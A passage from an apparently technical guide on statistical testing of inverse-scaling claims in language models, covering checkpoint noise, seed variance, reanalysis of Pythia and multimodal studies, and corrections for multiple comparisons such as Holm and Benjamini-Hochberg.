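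The study should also report the success rate at each size, with the number of runs. Four successes in ten runs give a 95 percent confidence interval from 12 to 74 percent. To compare two sizes, a researcher can use Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise if the same successes and failures were divided between the sizes at random. With ten runs per size, the one-sided p-value is 0.03 for a fall from nine successes to four and 0.08 for a fall from eight to four.

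The researcher should also report the average score among successful runs alongside the average over all runs. The researcher should fix the threshold for success before seeing the results and check whether other reasonable thresholds change the conclusion. If the two groups are far apart, any threshold in the gap between them splits the runs the same way. If the scores are spread evenly, dividing them into successes and failures creates groups that don't exist in the data.

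A claim that larger models do worse on a task should specify whether they learn it less often or perform it less well once they have learned it. Better training settings might be enough to fix a drop in the success rate. In the example at the start of this section, larger models learn the task less often, but the ones that learn it perform it no worse.

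## Testing for a decline during training

A decline during training takes less compute to study than a decline with model size, because a single training run produces many checkpoints. But scores fluctuate between checkpoints, so a decline may not last. Even a lasting decline may be specific to that run, since all its checkpoints share a seed.

### Movement between checkpoints

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion weights through training. Scores in most task categories kept fluctuating until the end, and larger models were not consistently steadier. The 13-billion-weight model's multiple-choice score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over the last fifth of its checkpoints. The difference between the scores of two of those checkpoints picked at random has a standard deviation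 of about 4 points, so comparing one early score with one late score isn't enough to establish a decline.

A better test compares the average of *m* checkpoints from an earlier period with the average of *m* from a later one. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent from one checkpoint to the next, the standard error of the gap is

SE = σ√(2/m).

Neighbouring checkpoints often have similar noise in their scores. If the correlation between neighbours is ρ and shrinks by the same factor with each further checkpoint, *m* checkpoints count as about m(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 points and each period has ten checkpoints. If the noise is independent, the standard error of the difference between the two periods' averages is 0.22 points. With ρ = 0.5, the ten checkpoints count as about three, and the standard error rises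 to 0.39 points.

The researcher should choose which two periods of training to compare before seeing the scores. Even if a model's ability never changes during a run, the best of 30 independent checkpoints will score about two standard deviations above the average. Comparing the best checkpoint with the last would therefore usually show a decline.

### Signal, noise and their ratio

Heineman and colleagues define the noise of a test as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last *n* checkpoints, divided by their average:

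noise = √(sum of (m_i − m̄)² / (n − 1)) / m̄.

They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise. The table gives their values at the scale of the smallest model in OLMo 2, an open series from the Allen Institute for AI. MBPP is a set of programming problems.

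| Test | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.180 | 0.005 | 39.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.193 | 0.021 | 9.4 |
| MBPP | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.9 |

The three tests spread the models about equally, but the noise on MBPP is fifty times that on HellaSwag.

The ratio describes how well a test separates models. Judging whether a particular decline is real requires comparing the size of the fall with the noise. At a score of 50 percent, the noise is 0.25 points on HellaSwag and about 1 point on ARC Challenge, so a 2-point fall between two checkpoints would be hard to explain as noise on HellaSwag but unremarkable on ARC Challenge.

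Estimating the noise takes more than a handful of checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues treated the noise estimate from 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge as the true value. Estimates from samples of five checkpoints fell within 20 percent of that value only 44 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for samples of 20. The 98 percent figure is too optimistic because the samples were drawn from the same 30 checkpoints. With independent, normally distributed noise, the figure for samples of 20 would be about 78 percent.

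### What one run can reveal about other seeds

Measuring checkpoint noise requires only one run, so it would be a convenient substitute for seed variance. Heineman and colleagues tested this by training 20 models with 1 billion weights. Ten differed only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of their data. Across benchmarks, the spread over a run's final checkpoints closely tracked the spread between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

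A researcher with a single run can therefore tell which tests are likely to have a large seed variance and avoid relying on them. The correlation does not show how large that variance is, because R² would be just as high if the spread between seeds were three times the spread between checkpoints on every test. And because noise differs so much from test to test, the error on any one test can be large even when R² is high, particularly on a narrow task unlike the benchmarks in the study.

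A run can score steadily across checkpoints and still be atypical. Each checkpoint's score combines the average for that training method, a random deviation specific to the run, and noise that varies between checkpoints. Averaging checkpoints reduces the noise but not the run's deviation.

### Averaging over checkpoints

The simplest remedy for checkpoint noise is to test several neighbouring checkpoints and average their scores. Heineman and colleagues compared pairs of small models trained on different text and measured how often the text that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. For the average score across 30 tests, using the last few checkpoints instead of only the final one raised this rate from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. The gain is modest, perhaps because averaging checkpoints within a run does not remove random variation between runs.

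Nishida and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints and testing the resulting model, and taking a majority vote among the checkpoints' answers. Both methods made scores steadier. But averaging the weights also raised the 13-billion-parameter model's overall score slightly, from 47.7 to about 48 percent, so it creates a somewhat different model rather than measuring the original more precisely. Averaging the scores is safer for a claim about decline. If weights are averaged, the same method should be used at every point in training.

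Smoothing can also create apparent trends. In a ten-checkpoint moving average, consecutive values share nine checkpoints, so even pure noise turns into long, gentle rises and falls. A test should compare periods that don't overlap.

### Kendall's measure of steady change

Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose in their ten runs with Kendall's rank correlation. For a list of *n* checkpoints, let *C* be the number of pairs in which the later checkpoint scores higher and *D* the number in which it scores lower. Without ties,

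τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The measure is 1 for a perfect rise, −1 for a perfect decline and near 0 for no overall direction. Over 21 checkpoints it was 0.99 on HellaSwag, 0.88 on ARC Challenge and 0.56 on COPA. A value of 0.88 means that the later checkpoint scored higher in 94 percent of the 210 pairs of checkpoints. On MMLU it was only 0.09 when the models had to pick a letter, but 0.95 when the software compared the probabilities of the full answers.

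Kendall's measure ignores the size of a change, so a score that falls by a hundredth of a point at every checkpoint gives −1. A score that falls for half of training and then recovers gives a value near zero.

The usual p-value for τ also assumes that, without a trend, every order of the scores is equally likely. Eight scores would then decline perfectly once in 40,320 cases, whether they came from eight checkpoints of one run or eight separately trained model sizes. But if a run's ability drifts, so that each score equals the previous one plus a step that is equally likely to go up or down, all seven steps go down with probability 1/128, which is 315 times as high. A perfect decline over eight checkpoints of one run is therefore much weaker evidence than one over eight separately trained models.

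According to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling 2.0 team monitored training only with tests that gave stable scores and agreed with performance after post-training, and reworked tests that failed these criteria. This makes sense for tracking general progress, but it could filter out a task on which the model is getting worse.

### The learning-rate schedule

In most training runs the learning rate rises briefly and then falls, often along a cosine curve, as in Pythia, so the amount of noise changes during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' internal representations changed most between checkpoints near step 2,000, where the learning rate peaks, and less and less towards the end. Noise measured over the final checkpoints may therefore be too low for judging a decline in the middle of training.

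The schedule also means that a halfway checkpoint differs from a model trained on half the text. Du and colleagues explain that a model performs best for a given amount of text if the learning rate reaches its minimum exactly when that text runs out. On an ordinary test, a halfway checkpoint probably scores lower than a model whose schedule ended there, so a fall from that checkpoint to the end understates the harm of further training. On a task like Memo Trap, the fall could instead overstate the harm. If models do worse there because they have learned common phrases better, the final drop in the learning rate could itself lower the score.

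Checkpoints from a single run are enough to show that its score fell, but showing that training on more text makes models worse requires separate runs of different lengths, each with a completed learning-rate schedule. Du and colleagues trained 28 models this way for another purpose, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

### The 64 points in Michaelov and Bergen's study

Michaelov and Bergen ran the best-known study of declines during training. They used 12 tasks already known for inverse scaling, made up of ten of the Prize winners and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. In MC1, the model has to give the one true answer a higher probability than any other answer. In MC2, the true answers together have to be more probable than the false ones. The study tested eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens.

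For each task they fitted the equation

accuracy = a + b × size + c × tokens + d × size × tokens + remainder,

with size and tokens on a logarithmic scale and centred on their averages. A negative *c* means that accuracy fell during training in a model of average size, and a negative *d* means that it changed for the worse as size increased. After a correction for the false discovery rate, both were significantly negative on five tasks: both versions of TruthfulQA, Memo Trap, Pattern Match Suppression and Hindsight Neglect.

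The significance tests treat the 64 data points per task as independent, although they come from only eight training runs. Subtracting the four fitted numbers leaves 60 degrees of freedom, which are the independent pieces of information available for estimating the noise. If the 12-billion-parameter run drifted downwards because of its seed, several of its points would be low together and would be counted as separate evidence of a decline.

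The repair is to reduce each run to one number:

1. Average each score over a few neighbouring checkpoints, which Pythia's 154 checkpoints per run allow.
2. For each run, fit a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of tokens, and keep its slope.
3. Fit another line to the eight slopes against the logarithm of model size. Its height at the average size is the average change during training, and its tilt shows whether larger models decline faster.

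Fitting two numbers to eight slopes leaves six degrees of freedom. For a two-sided p-value below 0.05, the t-value (an estimate divided by its standard error) then has to exceed 2.45 instead of 2.00.

Even without the raw scores, the published t-values are enough to limit how much the repair could weaken the results. The variation that the original equation leaves unexplained has three parts: the scatter of checkpoints around their own run's line (48 degrees of freedom), differences between the runs' average levels (6), and differences between their slopes (6). Step 3 uses only the slopes but, leaving aside the averaging in step 1, gives the same estimates of *c* and *d*. In the worst case, all the unexplained variation lies in the slopes, and each t-value shrinks by a factor of √(60/6), or about 3.2.

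| Task | Average change: published t | Worst case | Effect of size on the change: published t | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA-MC2 | −23.89 | −7.55 | −12.02 | −3.80 |
| TruthfulQA-MC1 | −11.45 | −3.62 | −2.97 | −0.94 |
| Memo Trap | −11.34 | −3.59 | −9.71 | −3.07 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −9.58 | −3.03 | −6.37 | −2.01 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.69 | −1.48 | −2.88 | −0.91 |

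Without correcting for the number of tasks, the average decline would remain significant in the worst case on every task except Hindsight Neglect. The faster decline in larger models would remain significant on Memo Trap and TruthfulQA-MC2. The worst case is unlikely, because some of the variation must come from the other two parts. If the three parts contributed in proportion to their degrees of freedom, the t-values would stay the same and all ten would still pass the stricter threshold.

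The declines on Memo Trap and TruthfulQA are therefore probably real, though the two versions of TruthfulQA draw on the same questions and shouldn't count as separate results. Michaelov and Bergen also note that McKenzie and colleagues saw broadly similar trends when they followed eight Anthropic models through training, which provides some further support.

This second family matters because the eight Pythia runs are not fully independent either. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have affected every size at once. No analysis of those eight runs alone could rule this out.

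The evidence is much weaker for declines that appear only in the largest models. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that performance on Resisting Correction and Repetitive Algebra may begin to decline at 12 billion weights, and performance on Redefine in the two largest models. Each suggestion rests on one or two runs. In the Anthropic family, only the 52-billion model began to decline on Resisting Correction. The 13-billion model, which is about the size of the largest Pythia, did not.

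### Declines that recur across seeds

PolyPythias has ten runs per model size, so readers can check whether a decline recurs across runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million weights, most clearly in the smallest models. They plot the median and the middle half of the runs. A formal test would compare each run's average score before and after the drop, using a paired test on the ten differences. If the score fell in all ten runs, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 1/1,024.

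By contrast, among the 410-million-parameter models, the two outlier runs described earlier had sudden drops in accuracy that the other eight did not, so either one alone would have suggested a large decline.

Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the drop in smaller models to saturation, which Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) examine in *Why do small language models underperform?* A language model summarises the text so far in a vector of *d* numbers, and its last layer turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If *d* is small, the last layer can't represent all the patterns of next-token probabilities that occur in real text. When Godey and colleagues restricted the last layers of larger models to fewer dimensions, predictions began to worsen below about 1,000 dimensions, regardless of model size. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model has 768 dimensions and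 its 410-million-parameter model has 1,024, which fits the finding that the larger model had no general drop in accuracy.

On its own, such a limit would explain why small models stop improving, but not why they get worse. The evidence linking it to the decline is that the structure of the last layer in the smaller Pythia models changed abruptly at about the point where performance fell. Godey and colleagues also found that loss rose late in training in models up to 410 million weights, so the decline was not limited to a few tests. In the 160-million model, accuracy fell between the lowest-loss checkpoint and the final one, from 79.6 to 73.4 percent on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 46.5 to 43.2 percent on ARC Easy. Choosing the earlier checkpoint by its loss largely avoids the bias that comes from picking the one with the highest task score.

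A decline can also be temporary even when it recurs across seeds. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences that mention one name twice and another once. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, the models began to rank "John", the repeated name, above "Mary". The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 31.7 percent at step 2,000, then rose to almost 100 percent. Its loss on ordinary text improved throughout.

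The same dip appeared in nine further 160-million-parameter runs, whose lowest scores ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 percent. Each of these is the lowest score from several checkpoints, so noise alone would put it below 50 percent, but with a dozen checkpoints and a few hundred prompts it would usually be in the mid-40s. For the original run, Dahiya and Blondin also chose the lowest-scoring checkpoint using one set of names and confirmed its low score with another.

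The nine runs provide somewhat less evidence than nine independent runs would. Three were supposed to differ from the original only in their starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the released models of this type vary neither the starting weights nor the data order. The other six runs still agree. The models also learned to copy the repeated name before they learned to suppress it, which is evidence of a mechanism. At three model sizes, transplanting one fully trained suppression component into the early checkpoints produced 35 to 68 percent of the eventual improvement.

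A comparison can miss a decline like this if it starts too late in training. Michaelov and Bergen's first checkpoint is at step 2,000, or 4 billion tokens. On the name task, that is the bottom of the dip, so a study starting there would have shown only improvement.

### The missing reruns

Saturation can't explain the declines on the Prize tasks, because it affects small models most, while those declines are steepest in the largest models. PolyPythias stops at 410 million weights, and each larger Pythia size has only one run, so there is no multi-seed evidence for the sizes where the reported declines are steepest.

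No later study appears to have rerun the twelve tasks on several seeds. The closest work is on other questions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), for example, follows all ten 410-million-parameter runs over 40 checkpoints each, but measures social bias.

Part of the gap could be closed without training new models. PolyPythias includes the three smallest sizes that Michaelov and Bergen used (70, 160 and 410 million weights). Testing all 30 runs at these sizes on Memo Trap would give 30 slopes instead of three, and would show whether the decline already steepens with size within this range. The 20 models with 1 billion weights each that Heineman and colleagues released could extend the comparison to a larger size, though they were trained on different text.

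The larger models could also be compared with these runs. If the ten slopes at 410 million weights varied little, the earlier formula for comparing one new run with *k* others could show whether the single 12-billion run declined by more than seed variance would explain. This would assume that slopes vary no more between seeds at 12 billion weights than at 410 million, which can't be tested with any released set of Pythia models.

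## Correcting for the number of tasks and models compared

Suppose a researcher compares a small and a large model on 50 tasks and tests each task for a fall, with a one-sided threshold of 2.5 percent. If size makes no difference on any task and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one apparent fall is

1 − (1 − 0.025)^50 = 0.72.

A study like this will usually find an apparent reversal even when no real one exists. Corrections for multiple comparisons lower the significance threshold to account for the number of tests. They differ in the kind of error they limit and in how many real reversals they miss.

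### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, *m*. For 50 tasks, the threshold becomes 0.025/50 = 0.0005. This keeps the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false finding across the whole set of comparisons, at or below 2.5 percent. The bound holds however much the tests overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

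The lower threshold also makes real falls harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of a given size, a study of 50 tasks needs about 2.2 times as many questions per task as a study of one task.

Holm's method, published in 1979, gives the same guarantee and always yields at least as many findings as Bonferroni. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The threshold can rise after the first finding because, if that finding is correct, at most m − 1 of the null hypotheses can be true. If it is false, the study already contains a false finding, and more of them would not change that. The same reasoning applies at each later step. *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections* cites earlier comparisons in which Holm's method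 was among the most efficient of its kind.

 *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for p-values and confidence intervals* (2021) is about randomised trials, but Holm's method works the same way on benchmark scores.

An example in the Python library *evalci* ranks nine models by their published MMLU scores, which involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. That is three times an original p-value of about 0.02. The multiplier is three because the other 33 pairs were already significant, whereas Bonferroni would have multiplied by 36. The example uses an unpaired test because only total scores were available, and a paired test might separate more of the models.

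### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Someone screening hundreds of tasks may accept a few false findings as long as most are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings declared, counted as zero when there are none. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, published in 1995, keeps this rate at or below a chosen level *q*:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
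2. Compare the p-value in position *k* with kq/m.
3. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that p-value and all smaller ones findings, even those that missed their own thresholds.

Here are ten invented p-values, with both α and *q* set to 0.05:

| Position | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
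| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, six tasks show a significant fall. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg five. Benjamini-Hochberg includes the third-smallest p-value, even though it is above its own threshold, because the fifth-smallest is below its threshold.

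The guarantee holds for tests that are independent or positively dependent. Positive dependence roughly means that a low p-value on one test makes low p-values on the others more likely. Tests that compare the same two models on different tasks are often positively dependent, and their false findings then tend to occur together. A rate of 5 percent can mean that 19 studies in 20 have no false findings and that all the findings in the remaining study are false.

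Comparing every pair of several models can violate this condition. If a middle-sized model happens to do badly, it looks worse than the smaller models, which suggests a reversal, but it also looks worse than the larger ones, which suggests the opposite. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that dividing *q* by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

restores the guarantee under any kind of dependence. For ten tests the sum is about 2.9, and only the first of the five findings survives. For 10,000 tests it is about 9.8.

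### Choosing a correction

*Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) recommends controlling the family-wise error rate when there are few hypotheses and the false discovery rate when there are many. It gives no cutoff for "many" and asks researchers to justify their choice in advance. The choice also depends on how the results will be used. Holm's method suits a finding that has to stand on its own, such as a headline claim that larger models are worse at a task, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for candidates that someone will test again.

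Sometimes the question is only whether anything got worse. Kübler and colleagues offer three tests for this. The first pools the discordant questions from all tasks. The second takes the task with the most significant drop and simulates how large the biggest drop would be by chance. The third, Fisher's method, adds up the logarithms of the p-values from *T* independent tasks and compares

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

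with a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. For the ten p-values above, this gives a combined p-value of about 0.000003. That is very strong evidence that performance fell on at least one task, but it doesn't identify which.

The three tests can disagree. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points overall, and its pooled p-value was 0.21. The other two p-values were 0.014 and 0.013, which suggests the loss was concentrated in particular tasks. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which allows false alarms up to 15 percent of the time. Splitting a task into subtasks can change the other two p-values, but not the pooled one.

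*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most detailed recent advice on comparisons among several models and introduces evalstats, a free Python package. In simulations with 3 to 20 models and pass-or-fail scores, Holm's method produced a false finding in 2.3 percent of studies, well below the 5 percent limit. Standard corrections are often this cautious when all the models answer the same questions, so they miss real differences.

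For tests with at least 30 questions, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method, which resamples the data many times to see how large the biggest differences get by chance. This accounts for the overlap between comparisons, but the method can produce too many false positives when scores are very lopsided. For shorter tests, or when any model has fewer than five right answers or fewer than five wrong ones, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method instead.

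Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by ruling out logically impossible combinations of equal pairs, as *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) explains. If models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both. So with three models, once one difference is established, at most one pair can still be equal, and the next threshold is α instead of Holm's α/2.

For confidence intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which gives each of *m* intervals a confidence level of (1 − α)^(1/m). With ten intervals and α = 0.05, each becomes a 99.5 percent interval.

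Large sets of comparisons also need precise p-values. A test based on 10,000 random shuffles can't return a p-value below about 0.0001, which may be above the corrected threshold however large the difference is.

### 375 reversals among 10,434 comparisons

*On the Limits of Scale*, an October 2026 study by Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, shows how much the choice of correction can matter. It tested 19 models that handle both images and text, from four families: eight sizes of InternVL3.5, six of Qwen3-VL, three of Gemma 3 and two of Molmo 2. It grouped the questions into subtasks using the benchmarks' own category labels, and 222 subtasks had at least 20 questions. The four families contain 28, 15, 3 and 1 pairs of models, or 47 in total, so there are 47 × 222 = 10,434 comparisons.

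Saxena and colleagues reported a case of inverse scaling whenever the smaller model had a net advantage of at least five questions. They found 375 cases and calculated a one-sided McNemar p-value for each.

| Correction | Findings | Highest p-value allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg over the 375 cases | 54 | 0.0072 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg over all 10,434 comparisons | 16 | 0.000077 |
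| Benjamini-Yekutieli over all comparisons | 10 | 0.0000049 |
| Bonferroni or Holm over all comparisons | 10 | 0.0000048 |

The first three counts come from the study, and the last two can be calculated from its published question counts. The same ten findings remain significant under all three stricter corrections.

### Why the set of comparisons matters

The two Benjamini-Hochberg corrections use the same p-values but reach very different results. Correcting over the 375 cases does not account for how the study found them. Suppose there were no real differences, and we selected the 375 smallest of 10,434 p-values. The *k*th smallest would be near k/10,434. Benjamini-Hochberg over 375 tests would compare it with 0.05k/375, or k/7,500. Because that threshold is higher, all 375 would pass, even though all were false positives.

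Saxena and colleagues selected by net advantage rather than by p-value, so the bias is less extreme in their study, but it is in the same direction. They acknowledge it, describe the p-values as exploratory and report both corrections.

In one of their cases, which used 43 questions about artificial intelligence, ten questions were answered correctly only by the 4-billion-weight InternVL model and one only by the 8-billion model. The p-value is 0.006, which remains significant after correcting for the number of reported cases. But among 10,434 comparisons with no true difference, as many as 61 could be expected to have a p-value this low.

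With 16 findings, the threshold is 16 × 0.05/10,434, or about 0.00008. A net advantage of 13 questions is too small to meet it, because even a 13-to-0 split has a p-value of 1/8,192, or about 0.00012. The net advantage must be at least 14, and higher if the larger model wins any discordant questions.

The correction should count every comparison that the researcher ran or would have reported if it had come out differently, including those with other prompts, metrics and cutoffs. A laboratory that had planned only one of these comparisons would need no correction, even with identical data.

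A researcher can reduce the number of comparisons before looking at which model won each one. Running one trend test for each subtask and model family would replace 10,434 comparisons with at most 888 tests. It is also legitimate to leave out comparisons with very few discordant questions, since one can't tell from the number of such questions which model they favour, but not to leave out comparisons that the larger model won.

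### What the 133 and the 16 show

A p-value below 0.05 requires a net advantage of at least five questions, so the 375 cases include every significant comparison. The 133 significant results are therefore 1.3 percent of all 10,434 comparisons.

If no models differed, up to 5 percent of the tests could be significant. The rate would be lower in practice, because p-values based on a few questions can take only a few widely spaced values. With ten discordant questions, the chance of a significant result is 1.1 percent, and with 100 it is 4.4 percent. The larger model was also detectably better in 2,478 comparisons, where a false reversal was very unlikely. Excluding those, the 133 significant reversals are still only 1.7 percent of the remaining comparisons, so the raw count is not evidence of widespread reversal.

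If there were no reversals anywhere, fewer than one comparison would be expected to reach a p-value of 0.000077, but 16 did. Recalculating the p-values from the published counts shows which 16 they are. In the table, 4B means 4 billion weights, and an asterisk marks a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

| Family | Subtask | Larger model | Smaller models that beat it, with the split of discordant questions |
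|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Forensic Detection | 30B* | 2B (30–0), 4B (29–0), 14B (29–0), 8B (28–0) |
| InternVL3.5 | Cross-image matching | 30B* | 14B (21–2) |
| InternVL3.5 | Celebrity | 14B | 8B (31–6) |
| Qwen3-VL | Jigsaw | 30B* | 4B (45–9) |
| Qwen3-VL | Jigsaw | 32B | 4B (44–11) |
| Qwen3-VL | Multi-view Reasoning | 32B | 8B (38–8), 2B (37–8) |
| Qwen3-VL | Autonomous driving | 235B* | 30B* (23–0), 8B (18–1), 32B (17–1) |
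| Gemma 3 | Basic economic principles | 27B | 4B (31–3) |
| Gemma 3 | Particle motion and energy | 27B | 12B (18–0) |
| Molmo 2 | Jigsaw | 8B | 4B (43–12) |

The 16 findings are not independent, since only seven larger models appear in the table. All four findings on Forensic Detection, where a model must pick the real photograph out of four images, come from one InternVL model doing badly. In six findings, the "larger" model uses fewer weights per token than the smaller one, so those results depend on how one measures size.

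Some of the winning models were probably guessing. When Saxena and colleagues reran several of the strongest cases, the 2B and 8B Qwen models both scored 51.9 percent on Multi-view Reasoning, where guessing gives 50, and the 32B model scored 24.1 percent. On Forensic Detection, the 2B InternVL model scored 23.5 percent, about chance, and the 30B model scored 2.3 percent. A score that far below chance means the model consistently picks wrong answers. The scores stayed low when the options were reordered, so a preference for one letter can't explain them. The 32B Qwen model may have misunderstood the question, for example by reporting the objects' direction of movement instead of the camera's.

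The reruns also show that a net advantage of five questions means little on some tasks. With the same prompts and settings but different hardware, one advantage fell from 36 questions to 25 and another rose from 29 to 37. The average over the six repeated cases stayed at 31.5, so the large advantages are stable as a group. However, one of them shrank to nine questions when the answer options were reversed, with a p-value of about 0.13.

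### Recurrence across families

As further evidence that the pattern is real, Saxena and colleagues report that 13 subtasks show inverse scaling in at least three of the four separately developed model families.

Some subtasks would have cases in several model families by chance. Of the 222 subtasks, 76 have at least one case in InternVL, 54 in Qwen, 21 in Gemma and 20 in Molmo. If cases occurred independently in each family, about four subtasks would have them in three or more families.

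That estimate is too low, because cases are much more common on some benchmarks than others. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, InternVL has cases on 12 of the 14 subtasks, and Qwen and Molmo on 8 each. Shuffling each family's cases only within each benchmark raises the expected number of recurring subtasks to about seven. On BLINK, chance would give between four and five, and the study found five.

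Thirteen is still more than seven, and a difference this large would occur by chance only a few percent of the time. But the fixed cutoff of five questions probably explains part of it. Five questions are 25 percentage points on a subtask with 20 questions and less than half a point on one with 1,109, so large subtasks produce cases more easily in every family. The three recurring MMMU subjects have 119, 163 and 322 questions, while the average subject in MMMU's main test set has 59. Only four subtasks recur with a cutoff of ten questions, and none recur with a cutoff of 20. The recurrence is therefore modest evidence of a shared cause.

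### Persistence under step-by-step reasoning

The other reason is that when both models reasoned step by step, the smaller model kept a net advantage of at least five questions in 96 of the 375 cases. The larger model moved ahead by at least five in 101 cases, and the smaller model's median advantage fell from eight questions to zero.

Smaller models led by five or more in 26 percent of the selected cases, compared with only 3.6 percent of all comparisons with direct answers. This suggests that many of the selected cases reflect something real, even though 96 against 101 resembles the even split that pure noise would produce, because the larger model is normally ahead. The fair benchmark would be the rate for all comparisons under step-by-step reasoning, which the study did not measure.

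Persistence also can't rule out question sampling error, because both prompts used the same questions. If a set of questions happens to favour the smaller model under one prompt, it will often do so under another. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over the 375 cases, 18 of the new results were significant. Correcting over these cases is more defensible here because they were selected using different answers, but the shared questions still bias the new results toward the original one.

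Most of the cases that persisted involved perception. On BLINK, 42 percent of cases persisted, compared with 8 percent on the main MMMU test set. Part of the overall change came from smaller models, which lost accuracy in 251 of the 375 cases when they reasoned step by step.

### One trained model per size

Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot make these results support a claim about size, because each size in the study is represented by a single trained model. Models in the same family can also differ in training data and in the component that processes images. Saxena and colleagues say that their results do not isolate the effect of size.

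The shape of the curves is also evidence against a general decline. In 87 percent of the 171 combinations of family and subtask with a case, accuracy went up and down across sizes instead of falling steadily. In the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest model beat the largest by at least five questions in 9 of 666 comparisons. Most of the reversals are dips at one size, which an unlucky training run would also produce.

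## Finding single questions on which larger models do worse

Averaging over the questions in a subtask cancels much of the luck on each one. This isn't possible with a single question, so a reversal in which larger models do worse on one question is the hardest kind to establish.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, measured this luck on MNLI, a test in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two copies of BERT-base that differed only in their fine-tuning seed were within 0.1 points of each other in total accuracy but disagreed on about 8 percent of the questions. If luck of this size were independent from question to question, the earlier formula for the variance between runs would give total accuracy a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points on a test of 10,000 questions.

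Comparing one small and one large model question by question is therefore misleading. In one comparison, BERT-large got 4.5 percent of the test questions wrong that BERT-base got right, and 7 percent right that BERT-base got wrong. But when two BERT-base models with different seeds disagree on 8 percent of questions, each beats the other on about 4 percent. Seed noise alone could account for nearly all of the apparent declines.

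The same thing happens in other models. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but pairs of runs gave different answers to 5.2 percent of the questions. They also report that runs averaging 90 percent on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, were both correct on only 52 percent of the questions. That figure can't be right, because two runs with that average must both be correct on at least 80 percent.

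### Accuracy on one question

Zhong and colleagues trained BERT at five sizes, from 4 layers to 24. They pretrained each size from ten seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each task, which gave 50 models per size per task. Besides MNLI, the tasks were QQP (judging whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning) and SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive or negative).

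A size's accuracy on one question is the share of its runs that get the question right. If 40 of the 50 small models and 20 of the 50 large ones answer correctly, accuracy on that question falls from 80 to 40 percent. For question *i*, the change is

Δ_i = (accuracy of the large models) − (accuracy of the small models).

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise but doesn't remove it, so among thousands of questions some will show a large fall by chance. Zhong and colleagues use a random baseline to estimate how many.

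### The random baseline

With ten independent runs at each size, the method works like this:

1. Calculate Δ_i for every question.
2. Choose a threshold *t*, such as −40 points, and find the share of questions with Δ_i at or below it. Call this share D(t).
3. Divide the twenty runs into two mixed groups, each with five small models and five large ones.
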